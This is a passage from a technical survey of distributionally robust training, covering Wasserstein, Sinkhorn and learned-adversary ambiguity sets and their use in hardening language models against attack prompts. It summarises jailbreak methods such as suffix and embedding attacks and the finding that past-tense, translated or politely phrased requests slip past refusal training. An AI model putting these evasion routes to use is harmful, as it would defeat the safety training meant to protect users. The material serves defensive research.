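This is the Wasserstein problem with a ground cost of zero for moves up to distance ε and infinity for longer ones. The radius κ then has no effect, and the maximum in the dual runs over exactly the neighbours within ε. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) credits Staib and Jegelka (2017) with this observation. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) reaches the same result by taking the order of the distance to infinity. A Wasserstein distance of order k averages the k-th power of the length of each move and then takes the k-th root, so the longest move counts for more as k grows. At infinite order only the longest move counts, so the ball limits the length of every move.

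A limit on the average distance moved gives the adversary more freedom than the same limit on each move, because it can move some prompts less and others further. In the running example, if each prompt may move by at most 1, all of B becomes E and the loss is 0.110. If the limit of 1 applies to the average instead, and the other moves have a distance of exactly 10, moving all of B uses only 0.09 of the limit. The remaining 0.91 is enough to turn a tenth of type A into E as well, which raises the loss to 0.194.

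Training against a stronger adversary does not by itself make up for having too few examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that Wasserstein training on images suffers from the same robust overfitting as ordinary adversarial training, in which further training after a certain point makes the model less robust on test data. Their remedy is an ambiguity set that lets the adversary first move the data within a Wasserstein ball and then shift to any distribution within a KL limit of the result. They prove that the training loss over this set bounds the true adversarial loss with high probability, but the bound is informative only if the number of examples exceeds a multiple of the number of small balls needed to cover the input space, and that number would be enormous for the space of possible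 prompts.

### Perturbing token embeddings

For language models, the search for the worst neighbour was long the main obstacle. One common attack appends a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) avoided this search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A language model first converts each token v into a vector E(v), its embedding. Their adversary leaves the text alone and adds a small vector to each embedding, so that the defender receives

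E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(v_n) + δ_n, with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every i

Embeddings vary continuously, so ten gradient steps are enough to find a damaging δ. Each attack needed 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the model, while a suffix-search method needed 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that training with the suffix method took 299 times as much computation in total.

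Their adversary looks for the δ that makes one particular harmful reply most likely, and the defender learns to give a fixed refusal instead. This setup departs slightly from the min-max problem, as does the attacker reward of Paulus and colleagues. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations so that the defender does not learn to refuse everything. A second version, CAPO, replaces those conversations with a loss that keeps the defender close to the original model.

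Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests, using real text attacks that were not used in training. One attack, which uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, succeeded 40 percent of the time against a Zephyr model trained on suffixes and 10 percent of the time against a Zephyr model trained with CAT. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main test, but Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B trained with CAT still failed often against the rewriting attack. Repeating CAPO on Gemma without the perturbations did not improve robustness, which suggests that the gain came from the adversary rather than the extra fine-tuning.

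This success is puzzling because almost every point in the set corresponds to no text that a user could type. The limit ε was 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of an embedding, and two embeddings of average length are that close only if the angle between them is less than 6 degrees. The ball around one token's embedding contains another's only if the two tokens are nearly interchangeable to the model. The transfer to text attacks is therefore an empirical finding that membership in the set does not explain. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a theoretical account of why training on perturbed embeddings helps against real prompts. Zhang and colleagues mention a related result by Fu and colleagues (2025), that training against suffixes of one length also protects against suffixes up to roughly the square of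 that length.

The transfer can fail even under a very mild rewording. The harmful requests in the training data were nearly all commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, and the Zephyr model trained on suffixes, tended to refuse requests in this style and accept the same requests when they were phrased more politely. The Zephyr model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked whether it could please tell one, and it treated harmful requests the same way. It had learned to recognize a grammatical form, and moving each token of a command within a small ball does not turn the command into a polite question.

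### Moving preference data

Embeddings also make a Wasserstein ball usable in a different kind of fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on records that each contain a prompt, two replies and a label saying which reply a judge preferred. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, let

h = log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The loss is log(1 + exp(−bh)) for a constant b, so training makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than it was at the start. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimize the worst average of this loss over a ball around the preference data. Their concern is that the people who use a model may have different preferences from those who labelled its training data. Their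 sets therefore contain distributions of whole records, including replies and labels, and they run no tests with attack prompts.

The KL version weights each record in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), as in the exponential tilt. The Wasserstein version uses an approximation for small radii. If record i moves a short distance t_i in the worst direction, its loss rises by about t_i g_i, where g_i is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. When the root mean square of the t_i may be at most κ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average rise to κ times the root mean square of the g_i. Training therefore minimizes

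average loss + κ √(average of g_i²)

The loss has no gradient with respect to discrete tokens, so Xu and colleagues take g_i at the embedding layer. They use the average of g_i² rather than its square root, which they found too noisy with small batches. After this change, the coefficient still controls how strongly training penalizes sensitivity to the input, but it is no longer the radius of a ball.

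In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear and then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and fell sharply as the mixture changed, while both robust versions stayed stable. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama models on preferences from an automatic reward model and tested them on a public benchmark suite.

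| Model | Training | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B | KL version, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3B | Wasserstein version | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama 8B | KL version, τ = 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Llama 8B | KL version, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

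The Wasserstein version helped less than the KL version on the 3B model. Xu and colleagues had too little computing power to run it on the 8B model, since it needs a second gradient computation at each step. The benchmarks measure general ability rather than a known shift in preferences, so the scores are only indirect evidence of distributional robustness. The 8B model scored 0.03 in mathematics after ordinary DPO, lower than the 0.08 of a 1B model trained the same way, which suggests that ordinary DPO damaged the 8B model and that some of the KL version's gain may come from avoiding that damage.

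Robustness also requires more data in their theory. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the error in the robustly learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) with n records, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At those rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. It is an open question whether a better analysis could close the gap.

### What distance between prompts should mean

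The dual holds for almost any ground cost, so it gives little help in choosing one, but the choice matters a great deal. If moving from B to E also cost 10 in the running example, a radius of 0.05 would let the adversary move only 0.005 of the weight, and the worst-case loss would fall from 0.0758 to 0.038. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists as one limitation of robust preference training that the cost may not match what people regard as similar. *MixAT* (2025) distinguishes three neighbourhoods that attacks on a prompt use: its rephrasings, the prompt with altered or added tokens, and a ball around its embeddings. These correspond roughly to distances based on intent, edits and embeddings.

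Translations and past-tense rewordings make a good test. Hu and colleagues saw safety-trained models fail on both. For example, the harmless question "How do I bake bread?" becomes "How did people bake bread?" in the past tense and "Wie backe ich Brot?" in German.

Measured by the number of changed words, the past-tense version is at a distance of 2 from the original question and the translation is at 5, the maximum for texts of up to five words. A ball of radius 2 therefore includes the past-tense version and excludes the translation. It also includes "How do I bake bricks?", which is at a distance of 1 but asks for something else. In longer prompts, changing the tense takes more edits as the number of verbs grows, but the meaning changes no more than it does in a short prompt.

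The embedding ball of Xhonneux and colleagues probably excludes both versions. The ball contains only sequences as long as the original, and the German question has a different number of words and generally a different number of tokens. The past-tense question replaces two words, so it would fall inside the ball only if the new words' embeddings were almost identical to those of the originals. Adding real rewordings to training avoids this limitation, and *MixAT* mixes some text attacks into continuous training at a similar running time, according to Zhang and colleagues. A developer could also measure distances between single vectors that each summarize a whole prompt. A model trained to give translations similar vectors would place the German question close by, but these distances depend entirely on which differences between prompts have little effect on the trained model's vectors.

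Intent brings both versions near. Sinha and colleagues show how to build such a requirement into the cost. When they perturb an image but want its label to stay the same, they add an infinite cost to any move that changes the label. For prompts, the corresponding cost is

c(x, x') = c₀(x, x') + ∞ if x' asks for something different from x

A judge has to decide whether a reworded prompt still asks for the same thing, which is hard when the rewording puts the request in the past tense. Someone who asks how people once did something may want a history lesson or a set of instructions. If the judge treats the past-tense version as a different request, it drops out of the set and the defender gets no protection against it. If the judge treats it as the same request, the defender learns to refuse historians' legitimate questions. The adversary will also search for the judge's mistakes, because it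 can use any prompt that the judge wrongly accepts as a rewording.

The remaining term c₀ must still assign different costs to different rewordings. If it is zero, the set contains the worst wording of each request in any language or code, however unlikely anyone is to use it. Blanchet and Murthy do not require the cost to be symmetric, which is useful here because a user can state a disguised request plainly with little effort, while inventing the disguise may take skill. One natural choice would assign a low cost to a rewording that a person or a language model would often produce from x.

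### Spreading the adversary's choice

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021) developed a method that can use such a cost directly. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* starts from two weaknesses of the Wasserstein ball. The developer has to solve a difficult maximization for every x, and the worst case then concentrates on a handful of points, which may be a poor model of what will happen. The Sinkhorn distance adds a charge for concentration:

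min_π {Σ π(x, x') c(x, x') + β KL(π ‖ p × ν)}

Here ν is a reference measure over prompts, such as one that gives every string equal weight, and p × ν is the plan that spreads every x over destinations in the same way. The constraints on π are the same as before.

The dual follows from the result for KL penalties in the previous section. Write each plan as p(x)γ_x(x'), where γ_x is the distribution of places to which x moves. With a price λ on the total cost, the adversary solves a separate problem for each x:

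maximize E_{x'∼γ_x}[ℓ(x') − λc(x, x')] − λβ KL(γ_x ‖ ν)

This is a KL penalty with temperature τ = λβ, so the maximum is again a log-average of exponentials. The worst-case loss over a Sinkhorn ball of radius κ is therefore

min_{λ ≥ 0} {λκ + λβ E_{x∼p}[log E_{x'∼ν}[exp((ℓ(x') − λc(x, x'))/(λβ))]]}

which is the dual that Wang and colleagues prove under weak conditions. As β shrinks to zero, the logarithm approaches the maximum over x' and the Wasserstein dual returns.

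The worst case itself has a simpler description. Define a kernel K_x, a distribution over the neighbours of x, proportional to ν(x') exp(−c(x, x')/β). The adversary sends x to

γ_x(x') ∝ K_x(x') exp(ℓ(x')/τ)

so it tilts the neighbourhood of each starting prompt towards high loss. The ball limits the KL divergence of γ_x from K_x, averaged over x. The share of traffic that starts from each x stays fixed, whereas a KL ball around the mixture of all the kernels would also let the adversary favour some starting prompts over others. For this reason the loss over that larger ball is an upper bound on the Sinkhorn loss.

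In the running example, costs of 1 and 10, β = 0.218 and a ν that weights all types equally give a kernel that turns type B into E 1% of the time and almost always leaves the other types unchanged. The temperature determines how far the adversary exploits that 1%.

| Temperature τ | Share of B that becomes E | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 1% | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.037 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.065 |
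| 0.1 | 98% | 0.108 |

With a fixed penalty, the Wasserstein adversary switched from moving none of B to moving all of it. Here the share of B that moves rises gradually. If B had several bad rewordings, each would receive weight according to its loss and its probability under the kernel.

Wang and colleagues report that, on stock-keeping, investment and classification problems, the method consistently gave better results on new data than average-loss training or KL and Wasserstein sets. None of these problems involved language. The method's main attraction for prompts is that the developer can choose the kernel instead of the cost. If a language model rewrites x as x' with probability K_x(x'), then setting c(x, x') = −β log K_x(x') and taking ν to be the counting measure on strings gives back exactly that kernel. An attacker that rewrites seed prompts under a KL penalty has much the same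 form.

Sampling can then replace the search for the worst rewording, but the samples must again include the dangerous rewordings. With the one percent kernel, 100 sampled rewordings of a type B prompt have a 63 percent chance of including at least one E.

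## Sets defined by a learned adversary

Wasserstein and Sinkhorn balls need a distance between prompts, and Michel points out that language has no standard one. Balls that reweight existing prompts avoid this problem but let the adversary pick any collection of those prompts, however unrelated. Training a neural network as the adversary is a compromise. The ambiguity set then contains only distributions that the network can represent for some parameters ψ, and their divergence from p is usually limited too.

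In the running example, suppose the adversary can tell everyday requests (A) from harmful ones (B, C and D) but can't distinguish among B, C and D. It must then give all three the same likelihood ratio. Within a KL radius of 0.447, it can raise the share of harmful prompts from 10 to 47 percent.

| Type | Nominal | Full KL ball | Adversary that sees only the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.704 | 0.530 |
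| B | 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.423 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.128 | 0.042 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.005 |
| Average loss | 0.0333 | 0.159 | 0.083 |

The restricted adversary uses most of its radius on type B, which the defender handles fairly well, so its worst-case loss is about half that of the full ball. The guarantee is also narrower, and doesn't cover the hostile mix of users, which has a loss of 0.101. That mix is in the full ball but not in the restricted set, because it multiplies the share of type B by 1.1 and the share of type D by 50.

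The restriction helps when some of the losses are wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly scores every reply to one everyday prompt in 200 as harmful. At a temperature of 0.2, the exponential tilt gives these misjudged prompts 32 percent of the weight, and C and D together only 13 percent. The restricted adversary cannot weight the misjudged prompts differently from other everyday ones, so they keep about 0.4 percent of the weight. Real adversary networks can make much finer distinctions than this one, but they also raise the weight of prompts more easily when those prompts have something in common.

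### P-DRO

Michel and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as parametric DRO, or P-DRO. They trained classifiers, so each example is a text x with a label y, and their adversary q_ψ is a small language model that assigns a probability to each such pair. The problem is

min_θ max_ψ E_{(x,y)∼q_ψ}[ℓ_θ(x,y)] subject to KL(q_ψ‖p) ≤ κ

One could update θ and ψ together by gradient steps, but no theorem guarantees that these steps converge, or even that a stable solution exists. Michel and colleagues made the problem tractable with a series of approximations, which also change the ambiguity set.

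The most important approximation concerns the classifier's training data. The direct method would sample pairs from q_ψ and train the classifier on them. The adversary would then be the classifier's only source of examples, and the classifier would learn from whatever nonsense it produced. Training q_ψ for high loss makes this likely, since an easy way to raise the loss of a good classifier is to attach the wrong label to a text. P-DRO therefore trains the classifier only on real examples and uses the adversary to weight them. The correct weight is the likelihood ratio q_ψ/p, but p is unknown. Michel and colleagues replace it with q_ψ0, the same language model after ordinary training on the dataset and before the contest begins:

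E_{(x,y)∼p}[(q_ψ(x,y)/q_ψ0(x,y)) ℓ_θ(x,y)]

The adversary starts at ψ0, so all weights are initially 1 and the first step is ordinary training. If the adversary later triples the probability it assigns to a review, that review counts three times as much. The weights depend only on this change in probability, so even a poor model of text can produce useful ones. Michel and colleagues checked this on the film reviews described in the first section, using a weaker language model with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 227 instead of 50. Accuracy on the worst group was 44 percent with the weaker model and 35 percent with the better one, though results varied widely between runs.

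### Training the adversary

Keeping a language model inside a KL ball would mean moving its parameters back into the ball after every step, which is itself a hard optimization problem. P-DRO instead penalizes KL divergence with a fixed coefficient τ. Under this penalty, the best distribution overall is the exponential tilt q_τ, and the best one the network can represent is the q_ψ that minimizes KL(q_ψ‖q_τ).

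That divergence is an average over samples from q_ψ, which gives very noisy gradients, and computing it requires the unknown p. Michel and colleagues therefore minimize the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q_τ‖q_ψ). Dropping terms that do not depend on ψ leaves

minimize −(1/Z_τ) E_{(x,y)∼p}[exp(ℓ_θ(x,y)/τ) log q_ψ(x,y)]

The adversary is trained like an ordinary language model on real examples, with each example weighted by exp(ℓ/τ). It learns to assign more probability to texts like those on which the classifier does badly, and this doesn't require sampling from it.

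Michel and colleagues call the reversal "a rather crude approximation", because the two directions can favour different distributions when the network cannot represent the tilt exactly. For example, when the adversary sees only the category and τ = 0.2, the correct maximization gives harmful prompts 18 percent of the weight. The reversed version gives them 30 percent, which is their total share under the tilt. The correct maximization would give them the same 30 percent if the temperature were halved to τ = 0.1.

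The normalizer Z_τ is the average of exp(ℓ/τ) over the whole dataset, so computing it at every step would require the loss of every example. An estimate from a single minibatch is biased. P-DRO instead averages over the last k minibatches, with k = 5 or 10 in the main experiments. A small k tends to underestimate Z_τ when a few rare examples have very large weights, while a large k includes losses from older versions of the classifier.

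The temperature τ affected worst-group validation accuracy less than the adversary's learning rate did. Michel and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.01, at which a difference of 0.1 in loss changes an example's weight under the tilt by a factor of about 22,000. An adversary that matched this tilt would put nearly all its weight on a few examples. When they changed τ to 0.1 or 0.001, accuracy stayed between 40 and 45 percent. A learning rate ten times higher or lower reduced it from 45 percent to 26 or 29 percent. This suggests that the adversary never got close to the tilt, and that its step size affected how far it moved from p more than τ did.

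### Choosing when to stop

Developers normally stop training when the average loss on held-out validation data stops falling. With P-DRO, that rule selected a classifier with zero accuracy on the worst validation group. Michel and colleagues instead save the adversary at regular intervals. They compute each classifier's weighted validation loss against every saved adversary and keep the classifier whose highest loss is lowest.

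The penalty does not enforce a fixed radius, so some saved adversaries may be too far from p. The procedure discards any whose estimated KL divergence on the validation data exceeds log 10 (about 2.3 nats), which is the divergence of an adversary that spreads its weight evenly over a tenth of the data. The cutoff therefore excludes adversaries that spread their weight evenly over less than a tenth, but an uneven adversary can still give a few examples more than ten times their usual weight. Cutoffs from log 5 to log 20 also worked.

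| Rule for choosing the classifier | Worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best average accuracy | 0.0% |
| Lowest loss against the worst saved adversary | 25.2% |
| Same, with the log 10 cutoff | 31.3% |
| Same, storing only one best classifier at a time | 32.2% |
| Best worst-group accuracy, with known groups | 51.0% |

The last row shows that training had produced much better classifiers than the rule could find without group information. The maximum over saved adversaries also covers only a few dozen distributions. It can expose a bad classifier, but the true worst case may be higher.

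In practice, P-DRO's ambiguity set is a smooth family of reweightings of the training data. q_ψ is a language model, so it could put weight on type E examples, but this would have no useful effect because the dataset contains none. P-DRO shares this limitation with the KL ball.

Michel and colleagues showed on a small artificial task that the limit on the adversary is still necessary. They generated 10,000 points in the plane from two clusters, one 50 times as common as the other, with a different class boundary in each, so no linear classifier could fit both. The adversary was a Gaussian of fixed width whose centre could move. Its KL divergence from its starting position is proportional to the squared distance the centre has moved, which made a radius easy to enforce.

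| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worse cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 49.8% |
| Adversary without a limit | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Adversary within a KL radius | 76.6% | 58.4% |
| Penalty and reversed KL | 77.0% | 64.3% |

The unlimited adversary diverged every time and left the classifier at chance. A fixed radius prevented this on average, but the worse cluster's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 9.3 points across runs. The penalty and reversed KL are a cruder approximation but were more reliable, at least on this task, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

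### RP-DRO

P-DRO needs a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, which limits where it can be used and makes it slow. The language model has to compute a distribution over its whole vocabulary at every position, while a classifier outputs only one label per text. P-DRO uses these probabilities only to form a ratio, so in 2022 Michel and colleagues replaced the language model with a network trained to output the ratio directly. They named the method RP-DRO, for ratio-based parametric DRO.

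The adversary is now a network that assigns a score f_ψ(x,y) to each example, and it can have much the same architecture as the classifier. Likelihood ratios must average 1 under p, or the adversary could raise the loss simply by giving everything a larger weight. RP-DRO enforces this within each minibatch of n examples:

r_i = exp(f_ψ(x_i,y_i)) / Σ_j exp(f_ψ(x_j,y_j))

The adversary maximizes, and the classifier minimizes,

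Σ_i r_i ℓ_i − τ Σ_i r_i log r_i

The second sum equals the KL divergence from equal weights, apart from a constant. Both networks take one gradient step per minibatch. This method drops the running normalizer and the reversed KL, and τ is the only new setting to tune.

As with the full balls, small batches narrow the set. In a batch of n examples, none can get more than n times its usual weight. In the running example, only 6 percent of batches of 64 contain a type D prompt, so D can receive at most 6 percent of the weight, whatever τ is. At τ = 0.1 on the film reviews, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5 percent with batches of 4 to 44.2 percent with batches of 64.

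### Comparison with the full balls

Michel and colleagues tested both methods on BiasedSST, a set of film reviews they had altered by adding the word "so" and a comma to the start of 95 percent of the negative reviews and 5 percent of the positive ones.

The second task was to classify about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, normal or spam. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on such data tend to wrongly treat features of minority dialects as signs of abuse. An automatic tool assigned each tweet to one of four varieties of English, and each group combines one of these varieties with one of the four labels. In the table, only the method in the last row used the groups during training.

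| Training | Reviews, worst group | Reviews, average | Tweets, worst group | Tweets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 95.1% | 19.6% | 81.6% |
| Chi-square ball | 4.7% | 95.1% | 15.7% | 81.6% |
| CVaR | 24.4% | 89.0% | 11.2% | 69.2% |
| KL ball | 28.1% | 92.5% | 17.5% | 81.2% |
| P-DRO | 35.0% | 84.2% | 30.3% | 79.9% |
| RP-DRO | 50.7% | 86.6% | 53.5% | 76.6% |
| Known groups | 67.7% | 77.9% | 55.2% | 72.4% |

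On the tweets, none of the three full balls improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, while RP-DRO came within two points of training with known groups. The gains came with lower average accuracy. On the reviews, P-DRO was 7 points more accurate than the KL ball on the worst group but 8 points less accurate on average.

On a smaller set of 25,000 tweets, P-DRO reached 69.1 percent on the worst group without losing average accuracy, compared with 54.1 percent for the KL ball and 53.2 percent for ordinary training.

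Part of P-DRO's advantage came from choosing the stopping point well. When Michel and colleagues used group labels on the validation data to choose among classifiers, worst-group accuracy on the larger tweet set rose from 17.5 to 43.1 percent for the KL ball and from 30.3 to 47.6 percent for P-DRO. This reduced P-DRO's lead from about 13 points to 4.5. On the smaller set, P-DRO still led by 14 points.

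Results on photographs were less clear. For birds pictured against misleading backgrounds, RP-DRO's worst-group accuracy was 73.5 percent, compared with 72.2 percent for the KL ball, a difference within the variation between runs. For hair colour in portraits, it reached 55.8 percent, well above the KL ball's 43.3 percent but far below the 89.2 percent reached when the groups were known.

These experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used classifiers that are small by current standards. They are still useful for comparing ambiguity sets because they varied the set while keeping the classifier and data the same.

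### Why a smaller set can do better

In a full ball, an example's worst-case weight depends only on its loss. An example can have high loss because the classifier neglects its group, but also because it is ambiguous or mislabeled. On the reviews, Michel and colleagues compared the highest-loss tenth of the validation data to the tenth that RP-DRO weighted most heavily. The neglected group, positive reviews beginning with "so", made up 9 percent of the first set and 26 percent of the second. The ten most heavily weighted reviews all came from that group. The ten with the highest loss included several whose sentiment was hard to guess from the text, such as a neutral description of an absurdist comedy labeled negative.

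A network can easily learn to raise the weight of positive reviews that begin with "so", because a single rule covers them all. Mislabelled reviews share no such rule, so the network would have to memorize them one by one.

To test this explanation, Michel and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones. At 10 percent noise, the lowest level, average accuracy with the three full balls fell by about 20 points, from 85 to 65 percent, while with RP-DRO it fell by about 5 points. As the noise increased, accuracy with the full balls quickly approached chance in every group. Accuracy with RP-DRO declined more slowly, and all the methods reached chance at 50 percent noise. Each method ran with only one temperature or radius, so a smaller ball might have done better, although the difference is large.

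But the network's limited capacity cannot be the full explanation, because a large enough network could memorize every mislabelled example and reproduce the worst case of the full ball. Michel and colleagues suspected that training both networks at once prevents this, since the classifier changes before the adversary can fit the noise. On an artificial task similar to the two clusters, they let the adversary take several steps for each step of the classifier. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and fell further for larger adversaries. With 100 steps, the classifier failed to converge.

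The guarantee in the first section requires the true maximum over the ambiguity set, but here a better search for that maximum produced a worse classifier. The effective set depends on the network, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps, and no formula describes it. P-DRO and RP-DRO are better seen as training methods that often help neglected groups than as ways to bound the loss.

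### The two directions of KL

P-DRO and RP-DRO cannot prepare a model for inputs that are missing from its training data. Wen and Yang trace this limit to the direction of the divergence. The balls so far restrict KL(q‖p), which they call the exclusive direction. The inclusive direction exchanges the two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The exclusive divergence is infinite if q can produce a prompt that p never produces, and the inclusive divergence is infinite if q never produces a prompt that p can. In the running example, the two divergences give different values for the same change.

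| Change to the nominal distribution | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| The hostile mix of users | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Only types C and D remain | 4.61 | infinite |
| 5 percent of all prompts become type E | infinite | 0.05 |

A limit on KL(p‖q) therefore allows new prompts, provided that the old ones keep some of their weight, but does not restrict what the new prompts are. The sum runs only over prompts that occur under p, so moving 5 percent of the weight to random characters gives the same divergence as moving it to E. At a radius of 0.447, the adversary can move 36 percent of the weight to any prompts. If it chooses E, the average loss rises to 0.363. The inclusive ball alone would be even more pessimistic than the balls it replaces, so something else has to keep the new prompts plausible.

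In GAS-DRO, short for DRO with a generative ambiguity set, a generative model does this. Wen and Yang mainly use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data by removing the noise in many small steps. Let J(ψ) be its error at predicting the noise that someone has added to real training data. The problem is

min_θ max_ψ E_{x∼q_ψ}[ℓ_θ(x)] subject to J(ψ) ≤ ε

Wen and Yang prove that the inclusive KL divergence, KL(p‖q_ψ), is at most J(ψ) plus terms that do not depend on ψ. An adversary that still reconstructs the training data well therefore cannot have moved far from p by this measure. Because of the extra terms, ε is not a KL radius, and developers have to tune it by experiment.

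The inner loop uses reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce inputs with high loss, and subtracts a coefficient times J(ψ) from the reward. The coefficient rises when J(ψ) exceeds ε and falls otherwise, whereas P-DRO keeps its coefficient fixed. The generator then produces a dataset, and the model trains on it, as it does when a prompt-writing attacker supplies the training data. P-DRO's main precaution is to avoid training the model on the adversary's own samples. Without that precaution, the limit on J(ψ) has to keep those samples from corrupting the model.

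Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasts of carbon emissions from electricity generation. They trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 other combinations of region and year, from California, Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

| Training | Average squared error | Worst of the 14 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
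| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Generated data, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| P-DRO with a diffusion model | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every test set. Part of the gain came from having more data, since training on ordinary samples from the diffusion model gave more than half of GAS-DRO's improvement over ordinary training. The adversary's contribution is clearest on the worst test set, where extra data alone helped much less.

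Error was lowest when the limit ε was near 0.015. A smaller limit kept the generator too close to the training data, and with a larger one the model was trained for conditions that never occurred. Halving the width of the diffusion model raised the error on the worst test set to 0.0608, whereas P-DRO had worked well with a weaker language model. This makes sense because P-DRO needs only weights from its adversary, while GAS-DRO needs samples that are useful for training. Training GAS-DRO took 1,897 seconds, compared with 149 for the KL ball, though a smaller type of generator reduced this to 494 seconds with a similar average error.

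In a second test, a very small network learned to recognize handwritten digits from one collection and was then tested on digits from both that collection and another, some with added noise. GAS-DRO averaged 71.5 percent accuracy, the KL ball 65.3 percent and ordinary training 62.0 percent. On clean digits from the original collection, the KL ball did slightly better than GAS-DRO.

Wen and Yang did not test the method on prompts. For an attacker that is a language model, the inclusive divergence KL(p‖q_ψ) equals the attacker's average log loss on real prompts, E_p[−log q_ψ(x)], minus a constant. A developer could therefore limit the divergence by requiring the attacker to remain good at predicting what ordinary users write. The attacker could still give some probability to strange new prompts, because its loss rises only to the extent that this makes ordinary prompts less likely.

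### Limiting the adversary through samples

The methods so far need access to a generative model's internals or its training data. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) requires only samples from the nominal distribution, so the nominal model can be a commercial system whose parameters and probabilities are hidden. The adversary is a second generator that the developer can train, and its distribution must stay close to the nominal one in Sinkhorn divergence.

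This divergence starts from the Sinkhorn transport cost in the previous section, written here as OT_β(p,q). That cost is generally not zero even when p and q are identical, so Zhang and colleagues subtract the cost of moving each distribution to itself:

S_β(p,q) = OT_β(p,q) − ½ OT_β(p,p) − ½ OT_β(q,q)

The ambiguity set contains every distribution q_ψ that the adversary's generator can produce with S_β(q_ψ,p) ≤ κ. This transport limit lets the adversary add outcomes that do not occur under p if they lie near outcomes that do, but only if the generator can produce them.

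To estimate the divergence, the algorithm draws M outcomes from each generator and compares the two samples. It then adjusts ψ to raise the loss, penalizing any amount by which the estimate exceeds κ. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between outcomes, no adversary within the limit can change the average loss on the samples by more than L√(κ + β log M). The search is not guaranteed to find the worst case when the generator is a neural network.

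The set also depends on the decision-maker's situation. GAS-DRO limits the average reconstruction error over a whole training set, which may permit large errors in one unusual situation. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the divergence between the two generators' outputs for the decision-maker's particular situation.

One of their tests is deciding how much stock to order when demand is usually regular but occasionally follows a different pattern. They measured the extra cost compared with ordering based on the true distribution. When demand followed the rare pattern, the extra cost was 22.6 with no robust method, 26.6 with a KL ball, 18.4 with a Wasserstein ball, 15.9 with GAS-DRO and 9.0 with their own method. On real retail data their method gained much less, reducing the average cost from 1,230 to 1,203. GAS-DRO's cost there was 1,712 because it ordered far too much.

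The other test used an existing model that predicts how pedestrians will walk. In each of 200 tasks, a robot planned a route past pedestrians using only those predictions, and the researchers then checked the route against the pedestrians' actual movements.

| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions taken as they are | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL ball | 14 | 90 | 200 |
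| Wasserstein ball | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Generative DRO | 11 | 55 | 195 |

The difference from the KL ball is only three collisions, although the difference in near misses is larger. The Wasserstein ball caused more collisions than using no robust method. It lets the adversary change each predicted path separately, so the robot planned for movements that people walking near each other would not make. Its detours then took it into the paths they actually followed. The generator had learned how pedestrians react to one another and kept its adversarial paths consistent with that. For the same reason, a language model might be a better source of adversarial prompts than a ball of edits or embeddings, most of which don't correspond to anything a user would write.

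Zhang and colleagues did not test their method on prompts either, and text would raise two difficulties. Their algorithm has to calculate how a small change in ψ affects each generated outcome. Stock levels and walking paths change smoothly with ψ, but a generated prompt stays the same until one of its tokens switches, so the adversary would need reinforcement learning or another substitute for the gradient. The Sinkhorn divergence also requires a distance between outcomes. Distance in metres works well for paths, but for prompts the developer would again have to decide how far a request is from its translation.

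## The ambiguity set of a prompt-generating attacker

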